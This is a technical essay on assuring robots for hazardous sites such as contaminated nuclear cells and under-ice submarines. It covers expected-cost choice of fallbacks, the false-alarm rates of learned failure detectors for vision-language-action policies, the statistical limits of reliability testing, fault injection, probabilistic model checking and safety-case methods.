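A simple way to choose is to compare the expected cost of each fallback. Designers first rule out any option that would take longer than the time to harm. For each one left, they multiply the probability of each bad outcome by its cost and add up the results:

expected cost = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + …

Each p is the probability of an outcome if the robot takes that option, and c is the severity of that outcome. The figures below are invented to show the method. A lost or wrecked robot has a severity of 1, a broken contaminated pipe 100 and an injured person 1,000.

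| Situation | Stop | Keep going | Hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked robot with a weak motor, near pipes | Waits for a crew: 30% lost, 0.1% pipe broken. **Cost 0.40** | Drives itself out: 10% lost, 1% pipe broken. **Cost 1.10** | Stops, then operator drives: 15% lost, 0.2% pipe broken. **Cost 0.35** |
| Submarine under ice with a dead thruster | 95% lost. **Cost 0.95** | Limps home: 30% lost. **Cost 0.30** | Link works one time in ten. **Cost 0.88** |
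| Humanoid with a failing knee, near a person | Cuts power: 50% wrecked, 2% injury. **Cost 20.5** | Sits down: 10% wrecked, 0.2% injury. **Cost 2.1** | Too slow |

The submarine's handover figure is based on an assumed 20% chance of loss when the link works. When the link is down, the submarine stays stopped and waits, with a 95% chance of loss.

The answers for the submarine and the humanoid would hold even with large errors in the inputs. The answer for the tracked robot is less clear, because the costs of stopping and handing over differ by only 0.05. Suppose its 30% chance of loss comes from a crew that needs seven hours to prepare, while radiation has a 5% chance each hour of disabling the motor they need for the recovery. If the crew could be ready in two hours, the chance of loss would drop to about 10% and the cost of waiting to 0.20, well below the cost of handing over.

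Driving out automatically would be better than handing over to a person if the chance of breaking a pipe were below 0.25%, or one drive in 400. To show this with 95% confidence, a team would need about 1,200 practice drives without a collision. They could run some of these in a simulator if it accurately reproduced the weak motor and the cell.

The costs need as much scrutiny as the probabilities. If a broken pipe cost 5 instead of 100, driving out automatically would have an expected cost of 0.15 and become the best choice for the tracked robot, narrowly ahead of handing over at 0.16. Hawkins and colleagues want the basis for the decision documented and communicated, because the people who judge a risk acceptable are often not the ones who bear it. Many operators would first set an absolute limit on the chance of injury, then use expected cost only to choose between options that meet it.

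### Which fallback suits which place

In a contaminated cell with a solid floor and a moderate dose rate, the robot should stop and let an operator drive it out, because stopping removes the time pressure that makes human takeover dangerous. Near a melted reactor, any stop should be short and have a deadline. The robot needs to leave at the first sign of wear or at a preset dose, while its motors and cameras still work. Tests that expose stopped robots to radiation until they can no longer drive out would show how long that deadline can be.

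A robot under ice should turn back by default, without waiting for a person. So should one in a deep mine or tunnel that blocks radio, if the route back is known and clear. In flammable gas, however, cutting the power may be right even if it means losing the robot, because a running motor could ignite the gas. A spacecraft should enter safe mode except during a manoeuvre that it has to finish.

A legged robot near people or fragile equipment should lower itself under control while it still can, and fold inwards if it loses power. Wheels are the better choice where the floor allows them. Manufacturers could settle much of the remaining argument by publishing how often their robots fall per thousand hours, how often they manage to lower themselves under control with a failed joint, and how far from their feet they land.

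In the most useful experiment on human takeover, trained operators would supervise a robot for several hours over a realistic communication link, and a rare fault would occur at an unpredictable time. Researchers should measure how long the operators take to make their first correct decision, and how often they override a robot that was already doing the right thing.

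## Can learned failure alarms be relied on?

An operator can take over in time only if an alarm sounds early enough. On benchmarks, the best learned detectors catch most failures and raise no alarm in most successful runs. But a robot in a contaminated cell should fail far less often than a benchmark robot, and its lighting, sensors and tasks may differ from those in its detector's training data.

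### How many alarms are real

Suppose 1% of a robot's runs fail, and its monitor catches 90% of the failures but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the successful runs. In 10,000 runs, there are 100 failures, of which the monitor catches 90. There are also 9,900 successes, and 495 of them set off a false alarm. Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, or about 15%. In general:

share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

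p is the share of runs that fail, d is the share of failures the monitor catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. In the table, d is always 90% and f is always 5%.

| Runs that fail | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 30% | 89% |
| 50% | 95% |

The real-robot data in *SAFE* contain equal numbers of failed and successful runs, as in the bottom row. If a detector's alarms are nearly always right on such data, about five in six would still be false on a robot that fails once in 100 runs. Improving the policy makes an even larger share of alarms false, because the robot fails less often but the detector does not raise fewer false alarms. For half the alarms to be real at a 1% failure rate, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to 0.9%.

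These figures count false alarms per run, however often the monitor checks. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses the same strict rule and counts a successful run as correctly classified only if the detector never raises an alarm. A threshold that 5% of individual checks exceed is far too low for this. If the checks were independent, a run with 120 of them would have a 99.8% chance of at least one false alarm, and keeping that chance to 5% would require a threshold that only about one check in 2,300 exceeds. Real scores change gradually, so the checks aren't independent, and it is safer to calibrate on the highest score in each run, as conformal prediction does.

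### Accurate in hindsight, noisy in use

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, show that a learned failure alarm can score well but be far from usable. They ran the policy OpenVLA on five simulated tasks, 20 times each, then repeated the runs with a black rectangle over part of the camera image, which cut successes from 57 in 100 to 17. At every step they recorded the activity of one of the policy's internal layers, and trained a simple classifier to recognise the last steps before a failure.

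In failed runs, the best classifier scored a step shortly before the failure higher than an earlier step 97% of the time. Without retraining, this fell to 69% when the camera image jittered instead. Mahato and Ren set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the steps in undisturbed runs exceeded it. A warning required two such steps in a row, but the classifier still averaged 3.32 warnings per undisturbed run.

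Mahato and Ren acknowledge limits to both results. The classifier's training and test runs shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the 97% doesn't show that it could predict failures in new runs. Simple rules determined when each failure occurred, and nobody checked them by hand. The warning count came from the same runs used to set the threshold. Some of the warnings may also have been justified, since the policy failed in 43 of its 100 undisturbed runs. The study is therefore better evidence against trusting hindsight scores than for any particular false-alarm rate.

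Simulated benchmarks can also make a detector look better than it is when failed runs last longer than successful ones. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) collected 262 failed runs, all of which lasted until the 220-step time limit. The successful runs ended sooner, so a monitor that only counted steps could separate the two groups perfectly. One real monitor, which measures how long the arm has gone without moving much, had a ROC-AUC of 98% over whole runs but only 64% over just the early part.

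### Do the alarms come in time?

Huang and colleagues argue that SAFE can detect a failure only after it has happened, while their own detector, ActProbe, raises the alarm before the failure is visible. Gu and colleagues, who built SAFE, marked by hand when each failed run went wrong, and they conclude that SAFE can raise alarms early, potentially before the failure.

The criticism is too sweeping, although two of SAFE's own real-robot examples support it. In those, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper. But on tasks it had trained on, the simpler version of SAFE had a ROC-AUC of 74% to 81% after the first quarter of a run, about the same as ActProbe's 70% to 83%. ActProbe was clearly better only on new tasks. ActProbe's main scores also measure how far into a run the alarm comes, not whether it comes before a person would notice the problem.

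It matters more whether the robot can still recover when the alarm sounds. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested this by saving the simulator's state every few steps and restarting several times from each saved state. Of 66 failed runs of one VLA, only 14 contained any point from which the policy was likely to succeed without intervention. The last such point came at a median of step 44, while the monitor for stalled arms raised alarms at step 133 on average. When the robot could pause, let go of what it was holding and back away before continuing, 33 of the 66 runs had a recoverable point, and the median for the last one moved to step 64.

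If the robot could only carry on after an alarm, every monitor tested was too late in more than half of the recoverable failures it detected. In the OpenVLA tests, alarms at random times would also have been too late in about 73% of the recoverable failures, so the lateness is largely due to how early these runs become impossible to save. Hardware faults can follow the same pattern. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026), the longer a joint stayed locked, the less often the robot completed its task after the joint came free.

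Assessing an action before the robot carries it out can gain time. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) add a network that predicts how risky the situation will be after each proposed action. They report a good balance between accuracy and early warning.

A late alarm can still be useful if the harm comes later than the failure. For example, when the tracked robot's gripper misses a bolt, an alarm is soon enough if it comes before the robot reports the job as finished.

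### When conditions differ from calibration

The conformal limit on false alarms is guaranteed only if new runs resemble the calibration runs. If dust on the lens raises the scores of successful runs, more of them exceed the threshold and trigger false alarms. If the dust instead lowers the scores of failing runs, the monitor misses more failures, and the operator can't detect this from the false-alarm rate.

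New tasks can have the same effect. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set a SAFE-style detector to a 5% false-alarm rate, it raised false alarms in 26.5% of successful runs on tasks it hadn't trained on. On new runs of familiar tasks, the simpler monitor that watches for a stalled arm had a much lower false-alarm rate, about 7% with each of the two VLAs they tested.

In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) tested how well a fixed detector works when the robot's job changes, using 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real arms. The detector's ROC-AUC was 62% on its original task. After a switch to another task or version of the policy, it fell to 54%, little better than chance. Changing the threshold could not fix this, because it doesn't change which runs score highest.

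They therefore retrain the detector's last layer after every run, using only whether the run succeeded. The threshold adapts separately. After a successful run, it rises by 0.045 if there was a false alarm and falls by 0.005 if there wasn't. The rises and falls cancel out when one successful run in ten has a false alarm, which was the target rate. The threshold doesn't change after a failed run, because an alarm in a failed run isn't false.

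In simulation, Jadhav and colleagues dimmed the light, recoloured objects, moved the camera, made the gripper's fingers slippery or weakened the robot's movements. The overall false-alarm rate stayed between 8% and 9%, but it rose to 19–37% when the light and the objects changed together. On the recorded real runs, the updated detector's ROC-AUC after a switch was 66%, compared with 54% for the fixed one. Both detectors scored 53% in the first ten runs after a switch, but by runs 21 to 30 the updated detector scored 71% and the fixed one 51%.

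This correction is promising for a warehouse, where a robot can repeat a task all day and a failure has minor consequences. It suits a contaminated cell less well, because the detector is weakest just after a change and needs some failures to learn from. If an alarm stops the robot, there is also no way to see whether the run would have succeeded, which is the information needed to adjust the detector. When nothing changed, the updated detector did slightly worse than the fixed one on the real runs.

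Engineers can also prepare for changes. *SAFECAST* (2026) alters the camera images and instructions, reruns the policy, and uses the results to train the detector and set its threshold. This improved on SAFE in simulation and on real robots, though it prepares the detector only for the kinds of change its developers chose. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) instead uses separate statistical tests to detect changed surroundings and degraded sensors. The tracked robot could use such a test to alert its operator that the failure alarm was no longer calibrated.

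### When the policy and the monitor share a weakness

Common-cause failures limit the benefit of adding monitors, just as they limit the benefit of redundant stop circuits. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of failures. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1% of failures. But if 5% of all failures come from a cause that also stops both monitors from detecting them, such as a bad camera, both miss 5.3%.

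A policy and its monitor can share a weakness if they use the same camera. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) turned a camera's image black or froze it while two VLAs were working. A black image is easy to detect, but a frozen one looks normal. When the wrist camera's image was frozen, the policies' movement commands pointed in almost the same direction as normal for the first 20 steps (one second in the simulator). By steps 50 to 79, they were essentially unrelated to the normal commands.

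Freezing the wrist camera from the start cut π0.5's success rate on one set of tasks from 95% to zero. In 36% of the runs, the arm pressed on something with more than 100 newtons for at least a quarter of a second. On a real arm, the policy failed all ten trials with the wrist camera frozen.

Suh and colleagues tested policies rather than alarms, but their results suggest that a monitor using the same images or the policy's commands would have had little to detect in the first second. Comparing successive plans could also fail, since an unchanging image may produce consistent plans. Checking for two identical frames in a row would be simpler and work better. A working camera's images always contain some random noise, so identical frames are a sign that the camera has frozen.

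If a policy mistakes a reflection for open floor, a detector that reads the policy's internal features receives the same error. A second detector should therefore use different sensors as well as different software. *CAPABLE* (2026) estimates what each motor can still do by comparing past commands with the arm's responses. This kind of estimate could reveal a weak motor even if radiation had ruined the camera image.

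### Tests with injected faults

Most detector studies count failed tasks, such as a dropped bolt, and don't show whether the alarm would detect a broken sensor or a weak motor. Fault injection tests this directly by causing a known fault at a known time. The simulator in *Failing Gracefully* (2026) can disable or loosen a joint, add noise or a growing error to a sensor, or break the gripper, each at four levels of severity. *Alpha* (2026) provides repeatable fault injection for robot arms controlled by language models, with matched fault-free runs for comparison.

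Mitrevski and Plöger (2023), in *Data-Driven Robot Fault Detection and Diagnosis Using Generative Models*, disconnected wheels on a mobile robot to test a detector that had learned how the robot's measurements normally vary together. The detector found 75.6% of the faulty cases, and 88.6% of its alarms were correct. Faults were common in the test data, so the share of correct alarms would be much lower on a robot whose wheels rarely come loose. Jadhav and colleagues also injected faults, in the form of slippery fingers and weakened movements, but their detector had to predict task failure rather than damage to the robot.

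### Making imperfect alarms useful

Defenders of learned alarms reply that a false alarm doesn't matter much if responding to it causes little disruption. With the rates in the opening example, 1,000 four-hour inspections would produce about 59 alarms. If the robot paused each time and the operator needed two minutes to look through its cameras, the checks would take less than two hours in 4,000 hours of operation. This argument is strong for the tracked robot on a solid floor, but weaker for a humanoid that is carrying something or surrounded by people, because it may not be able to stop safely, according to CMU Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits*. An operator who has learned that five alarms in six are false may also stop looking carefully.

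Combining several weak monitors can help, because they detect different failures. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) found that the best method varied from task to task on real robots, and suggests that internal features and visible progress provide complementary information. Designers still have to choose how to combine the monitors. Suppose two independent monitors each catch 80% of failures and raise false alarms in 5% of successful runs. If either can trigger the alarm, together they catch 96% of failures but raise false alarms in almost 10% of successful runs. If both must agree, the false alarm rate drops to 0.25%, but they catch only 64% of failures. The tracked robot could use both rules, slowing down when one monitor raises an alarm and stopping when both do.

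The threshold can also follow the cost of a miss. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues work out the highest false-alarm rate at which obeying a monitor is still better than ignoring it. In simplified form:

f* = (p / (1 − p)) × d × (saving per caught failure / cost per false alarm)

In their tests, an alarm made the robot abandon its attempt and reset. With one VLA, 13.7% of runs failed, and the stalled-arm monitor caught 88% of those failures. Each catch saved 0.09 resets' worth of time, while each false alarm wasted 1.24 resets' worth. The monitor would therefore have saved time overall only if its false-alarm rate were below about 1%. The rate was 7.25%, so the robot would have lost less time by ignoring it. Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would need a false-alarm rate below 2.0% to 3.3%, depending on the VLA, to save time overall.

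Backing away and trying again, instead of resetting, cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but no monitor was clearly worthwhile with these fairly reliable policies. A SAFE-style detector did reduce costs in some tests of a deliberately weakened policy, including one in which 34% of runs failed.

These calculations count only lost time, which is the main reason the limits are so strict. If each failure also did damage equivalent to one reset, and the alarm came early enough to prevent it, the 1% limit would rise to about 11%, and it would be worth acting on the same monitor's alarms. For a robot beside a contaminated pipe, where the damage could be equivalent to hundreds of resets, a low threshold and frequent pauses make sense. But a lower threshold can't catch failures that leave no trace in the monitor's data.

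### A trial that would settle it

In a convincing trial, the developers would fix the detector and its threshold in advance, then hand the robot to a separate team. That team would run it for hundreds of hours in changing light and dust, and inject sensor and motor faults that the developers had never seen, at times they couldn't predict.

The team should count misses and false alarms per operating hour, because percentages of runs can mislead. If 5% of runs have a false alarm, that means three an hour when runs last one minute, but one every 80 hours when they are four-hour inspections. If false alarms occur at a constant rate, about 300 hours without one would show with 95% confidence that they occur less than once per 100 hours. Catching all 30 injected faults in a test would show, at the same confidence level, only that the detector misses fewer than about one in ten faults of that kind.

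The team should run the same recordings through a timer, a frozen-image check and a motor-current residual, since a learned alarm that can't outperform these isn't worth using. For every fault the learned alarm catches, the team should also record whether the robot could still reach a safe state when the alarm sounded.

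## What evidence is enough before deployment?

A few dozen injected faults can test one alarm, but showing that a whole robot is safe is much harder, because an integrity level such as SIL 2 allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Developers can keep testing until they have shown that the failure rate is low enough, prove mathematically that the design is safe, or argue from many kinds of evidence, none of which would be enough alone.

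### How far testing can go

Suppose a robot has dangerous failures at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without one is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a long clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a team that sees no dangerous failures in n hours of testing can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n per hour. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour therefore takes 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, which is 342 years for one robot or nearly three and a half years for 100 robots running around the clock. The 65,000 hours that Agility reports for its humanoids would show only a rate below 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one dangerous failure in about 22,000 hours, even if none had occurred. A single dangerous failure during the test raises the requirement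 to about 4.7 million hours.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines a stricter target from aviation, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. The first failure would take about 114,000 years to appear on average with ten copies of the system on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough, because the bugs that remain are the ones that appear most rarely. Butler and Finelli used data on a program whose chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first bug fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation target, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

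Butler and Finelli found an exception but set it aside because it rarely applies to real-time software. If a system needs to respond only once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. A protective stop seldom has to act, so it is closer to this case than a learned policy is. A rig pressing the tracked robot's bumper every ten seconds would complete 3,000 presses in a little over eight hours. If the robot stopped every time, the team could say with 95% confidence that the stop fails less than once in 1,000 presses, at least while its parts are new and undamaged by radiation.

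Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked instead what a clean test says about the future. For an observer with no other information, the chance of another t clean hours after t₀ clean hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of completing another 1,000 without one is only even. An observer who expects a million failure-free hours after so short a test must have expected roughly that many before it began.

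It is doubtful that anyone can justify very high confidence in complex software before deployment. A good record helps less than one might expect, since ten successes in ten earlier projects give only an 11-in-12 chance that the next will succeed. Comparing independently written programs helps, but they tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Even a bug fix can introduce a worse bug, and retraining a learned policy is a bigger change than that. Operating hours from the old version should therefore count for little until the team has evidence that the new one behaves similarly.

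Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that their message still held, even though faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible. With enough simulated hours, the main doubt is whether the simulator and the program that checks the results are correct. They also denied setting a fixed numerical limit. How much dependability a team can show depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing.

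### Starting from what experts already know

Bayesian methods combine test results with an earlier belief about the failure rate. When tests show no failures, the result depends heavily on that belief, which experts can rarely justify in full detail. Conservative Bayesian methods require experts to specify much less. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which uses autonomous vehicles as its example, finds that limited prior knowledge can support useful claims.

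Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, developed a version for robots. An expert might say only that there is a 90% chance that the rate of catastrophic failures is below 10⁻⁶ per hour. The software considers every complete belief that fits this statement and finds the one with the worst result. After t clean hours, the highest possible average rate is the maximum over λ of:

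(0.9 a e^(−at) + 0.1 λ e^(−λt)) / (0.9 e^(−at) + 0.1 e^(−λt))

Here a is 10⁻⁶, the highest rate consistent with the expert's expectation, and λ is the rate if the expert is wrong. A very high λ is implausible after a long clean run, and a low one adds little to the average rate, so the worst-case λ lies in between. After 65,000 clean hours, the worst-case λ is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, which gives an average rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. If the expert had been only 50% sure, the average would be 5.3 × 10⁻⁶. These figures are averages, so they are not directly comparable with the 95% bound from the rule of three.

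This is a good reply to the 1993 papers for parts with a long history. An engineer with decades of failure records for a safety relay can defend the 90%, so less testing is needed. For a new learned policy, the 90% would be little more than a guess, and the result would depend on it. The basic method also assumes that tests are independent, but a team learns less from fifty runs past the same pipe under the same lamp than from fifty runs in different conditions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative approach to test runs that may be correlated in this way.

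### Causing the faults on purpose

Most hours of an ordinary test go by without a fault, so they provide little evidence about how the robot copes with one. Fault injection saves this time by splitting the failure rate in two:

dangerous failure rate = rate of faults × share of faults the robot handles badly

Suppose engineers know from records that the motor driver develops a fault once in 1,000 hours. They inject 300 such faults, and the robot reaches a safe state every time. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that the robot fails to reach a safe state after fewer than 1% of these faults, and so that motor-driver faults cause a dangerous failure less than once in 100,000 hours. Without injection, showing this would take 300,000 hours of operation with no such failure.

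On the tracked robot, the team could unplug an encoder, freeze a camera image, stop the controller's heartbeat signal or limit the current to one motor. For each fault, they would record when the alarm sounded, whether the robot reached a safe state and how far it travelled before doing so. They should introduce faults at the worst moments, such as during a turn beside a dummy pipe, and sometimes in pairs. They should simulate any faults that could wreck the robot.

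The saving depends on how closely the injected faults resemble real ones. An unplugged encoder goes silent, but a damaged one might give readings that are wrong but plausible. Repeating the same fault in the same place 300 times is closer to one test than to 300. The team can also inject only the faults it has thought of. For example, the accidental overload on Martin and colleagues' hydraulic rig was not on their list.

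### Calculating the chance of getting home

A proof covers every case a mathematical model allows, rather than a sample. The Safe-ROS team used model checking to answer yes-or-no questions about its safety program. Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely an outcome is, which suits a robot whose parts fail at random. Engineers describe the robot as a set of states and assign a probability to each move between them.

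The table is a small model of the tracked robot, with invented figures. Each row shows what can happen next, and a step in the "Inspecting" row lasts half an hour.

| Current state | Keeps inspecting | Gets home | Stranded | Sensor fault | Low battery | Both faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting | 80% | 13% | – | 2% | 5% | – |
| Sensor fault | – | 90% | 5% | – | – | 5% |
| Low battery | – | 96% | 1% | – | – | 3% |
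| Both faults | – | 60% | 40% | – | – | – |

In the notation of model checkers, the question is P=? [F stranded], the probability that the robot is eventually stranded. The answer comes from working backwards:

- Both faults: 0.40
- Sensor fault: 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.07
- Low battery: 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.40 = 0.022
- Inspecting: p = 0.80p + 0.02 × 0.07 + 0.05 × 0.022, so p = 0.0025/0.20 = 0.0125

One inspection in 80 would strand the robot. Engineers can also use the model to compare remedies. A spare sensor that cut the direct risk after a sensor fault from 5% to 1% would lower the total risk to 0.85%. A bigger battery that halved the chance of running low, so that the robot finished and got home instead, would lower it only to about 0.98%. Tools such as PRISM do these calculations for models far too large to solve by hand.

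Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, applied the method to an underwater robot that turns valves. Their software checks the model before a mission and rechecks it during the mission with new data. It does most of the computation beforehand by deriving a formula for the result, so the robot only has to put in updated numbers. If the chance of failure becomes too high, the robot can switch to another control policy or abort. The check is separate from the planner that chooses the robot's actions.

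Their software handles catastrophic failures separately, using the conservative method. Engineers normally redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the old failure data obsolete. The data on the current design therefore contain only successes, and an ordinary estimate from those data would be far too optimistic.

For common faults, the software uses ranges of probabilities. Suppose experts expect a sensor fault in 1% to 3% of steps, and the software gives that estimate as much weight as 50 to 200 observed steps. If two faults occur in the next 100 steps, the range narrows to 1.3% to 2.7%. If eight occur, it rises and widens to 3.3% to 6.3%, because the data conflict with the experts' estimate. In the small model, with the chance of continuing still at 80%, the chance of being stranded would then be 1.7% to 2.8%. A robot that had to stay below 1.5% should not go in. Zhao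 and colleagues' 2023 framework also calculates with ranges, in a case study of offshore wind-turbine inspection and repair. They warn that errors in single-number estimates can grow during the calculation and lead the robot to a wrong decision.

### What the proof leaves out

The answer of one in 80 is exact for the model, but the model has no state in which the tether snags or the policy misclassifies a reflection as open floor. It also assumes a constant sensor fault rate. A better model for a radioactive cell would have separate states for low, medium and high doses, each with its own fault rate.

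Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof can also contain a mistake, in which case nobody knows whether the true failure rate is slightly or vastly worse than the proof implied. In 2011, they complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Checking proofs by computer reduces the risk of a mistake, but it can't show that the engineers described the cell correctly.

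A learned policy is also hard to model. Fisher, Dennis and Luckcuck (2022), in *Can we use autonomous robotic systems in hazardous environments?*, consider strong proof essential for high-level choices, such as whether to abandon a mission, but accept that it may not be possible for image classification. On the tracked robot, a team could prove that the software always turns the robot back when the dose monitor signals it to, but would need to test whether the camera system recognises every pipe.

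### Building a safety case

A safety case brings these kinds of evidence together. It starts with a broad claim and breaks it into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. In the SACE guidance (version 1.1, July 2026), Hawkins and colleagues start with the claim that the robot is sufficiently safe throughout its working life. One branch of the argument covers the time the robot spends inside its operating domain, and another covers the time it spends outside.

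Part of the first branch concerns hazardous failures. A design can meet every safety requirement and still do something dangerous that no requirement mentions. Analysts look for such behaviour by going through the design with a list of guidewords, each of which suggests a way a component could depart from its intended behaviour. The table applies some of them to the tracked robot's camera system. Hawkins and colleagues propose adding the last two for autonomous systems.

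| Guideword | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| More | Detects two pipes where there is one |
| Less | Detects one pipe where there are two |
| Part of | Detects a pipe but not the valve handle that sticks out of it |
| Other than | Classifies a reflection as open floor |
| Intermittent | Loses the pipe in every third image |
| Erroneous but credible | Shows a frozen image of an empty floor |

Once the engineers have chosen parts, they can study how each one is known to fail. They then need to address every failure that could do harm by changing the design, restricting where and how the robot works, or adding a safety requirement. For the frozen image, they could require a check for identical frames. For the reflection, they could restrict the robot to dry cells or add a different kind of sensor. They repeat the analysis after any design change, because the change can cause new problems. A new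 floor sensor might raise false alarms that leave the robot standing in the most radioactive corner of the cell.

The SACE guidance goes only as far as the requirements for individual components. A companion method from York, Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), covers components that use machine learning. Applying SACE might produce a requirement that the camera system detect every pipe at least 50 centimetres away, and AMLAS would then guide the argument that a particular trained network meets it. SASWG's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) is complementary guidance that also focuses on machine learning and isn't tied to any one form of safety argument.

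### Leaving the operating domain

The tracked robot can leave its operating domain without moving if a pipe leaks and wets the floor. The domain's boundary can also be vague. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot that can work in rain but not in snow, and has to decide what to do in sleet.

Robots often can't measure the boundary directly, so they need a substitute measure. In one of the SACE examples, a car uses the rainfall that triggers its fast wipers as the limit for driving itself, which is acceptable because the real limit is higher. The substitute also needs a margin for slow or inaccurate sensors. Suppose the tracked robot's domain ends at 10 gray per hour. Its dose sensor can read 10% low and takes five seconds to respond, during which the robot travels a metre and the dose rate may rise by 1 gray per hour. The true rate must therefore be no more than 9 gray per hour when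 the alarm sounds, so the alarm must be set at a reading of 8.1.

The team has to test the robot as it approaches and crosses the boundary from inside, and as it comes back. The robot might react too late, miss the boundary or detect one that isn't there. It might also switch rapidly between "inside" and "outside". To prevent this, it could switch to "outside" at a reading of 8.1 but resume work only after the reading has stayed below 7 for a full minute.

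Hawkins and colleagues then use a four-state model to examine who is in control on each side of the boundary. The examples here are for the tracked robot.

| State | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Robot drives itself | 1. The policy inspects a dry cell | 2. The policy keeps driving after the floor gets wet |
| Robot does not drive itself | 3. The operator drives across a dry floor | 4. The operator drives through the puddle |

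Moving from state 1 to state 2 increases the risk, so time in state 2 should be short. The robot can leave state 2 by backing onto dry floor (state 1) or by handing over to the operator (state 3 or 4). Handing over is safe only if the operator has had time to get ready. The robot should never move from state 3 or 4 into state 2, because the policy would then be starting up in conditions for which nobody has assured it. A simple safeguard is a reset button that returns control to the policy only while the boundary monitor reports that the robot is inside its domain.

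For remote robots, the model needs a fifth state, in which the robot has stopped, its link is dead, and neither it nor an operator is driving. The robots stranded at Fukushima ended up in this state, so a safety case should specify how a robot enters it, how long it can stay there and how it gets out.

The minimum risk strategy seldom comes down to a single response, because the robot can leave its domain in several ways. A drone that normally lands when in trouble should not necessarily do so after the wind has blown it out to sea. For the tracked robot, the strategy might be:

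- If the dose rate is too high, reverse along the route it came by, because the dose rate there was acceptable a minute ago.
- If the floor is wet, stop and ask the operator, because reflections could mislead the policy.
- If the link is also down, wait until the remaining dose allowance is only just enough for the trip out, then retrace the route slowly with the whiskers active.

The third rule has the robot drive across a wet floor, which the second rule forbids. Crossing may still be the lesser risk, but the team should make that decision in advance and test it with faults present. A robot that retraces its route perfectly when both motors work may not manage it when one is weak.

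SACE gives a team a thorough list of questions, but it doesn't define what counts as safe enough. Hawkins and colleagues take that definition as an input, and the activities they describe end before the robot goes into service.

### Advice written with a nuclear regulator

Three ONR staff members helped write *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous places by Luckcuck, Fisher and colleagues. It recommends using proofs, simulations and physical tests to check one another. A proof covers every case in its model, a physical test is realistic, and a simulation falls between them in coverage and realism. If a physical test contradicts a proof, the model behind the proof probably needs correcting. Even a crude simulation can be valuable. In one study the paper cites, 32 of the 33 bugs from a robot's field test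 also appeared in a low-fidelity simulation.

One proposal is to use the strongest verification methods on the parts that matter most for safety, so that a team doesn't have to prove everything about the robot. Verified runtime monitors would keep any learned component within agreed limits. The robot would also monitor its own health, for example by listening for unusual noise or vibration, and use the results to predict failures and plan its work. For radioactive sites, the team would first work out how long each part should last at the expected dose rate, then give those figures to the health monitor.

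Their most demanding principle is that a team must be able to show that it can safely reach or remove the robot even if some or all of it has failed. For the tracked robot, the crew should not only show that it can drive back on a weak motor, but also switch it off completely in a mock-up of the cell, with the brakes locked and the arm stuck at its most awkward angle, and pull it out by the tether without touching a pipe. The robot could fail this test if a brake won't release, as happened with the 22-metre arm at Fukushima.

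The white paper also advises against letting a robot keep learning after deployment unless absolutely necessary. This advice applies to failure alarms that retrain themselves after every run and to robots that search for a new gait in the field. A team could reasonably make an exception for a robot that would otherwise be lost, provided a verified guard limits what the robot can try.

### Do safety cases persuade their own authors?

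Critics argue that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a robot is safe will look for evidence that it is. The SACE templates add to this problem because their claims are all positive, for example that the team has correctly identified the potential hazardous failures, and the engineer who has to fill in the evidence is under pressure to find evidence that supports them.

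Defenders reply that someone who did not write the argument should look for flaws in it. Hawkins and colleagues call for design reviews by someone who did not do the design work, and suggest that high-risk systems may need a reviewer from a different organisation. A reviewer who only reads documents may still adopt the assumptions in them. The review would be more convincing if reviewers could choose which faults to inject without telling the developers.

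A second reply, which Littlewood and Strigini favoured in 2011, is to state doubts openly and quantify them. Suppose tests support a claim with 95% confidence if the mock-up resembles the real cell, and the team is 90% sure that it does. If the team has no confidence in the claim otherwise, its overall confidence is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. More testing in the same mock-up could never raise this above 90%, so further money is better spent on surveying the cell.

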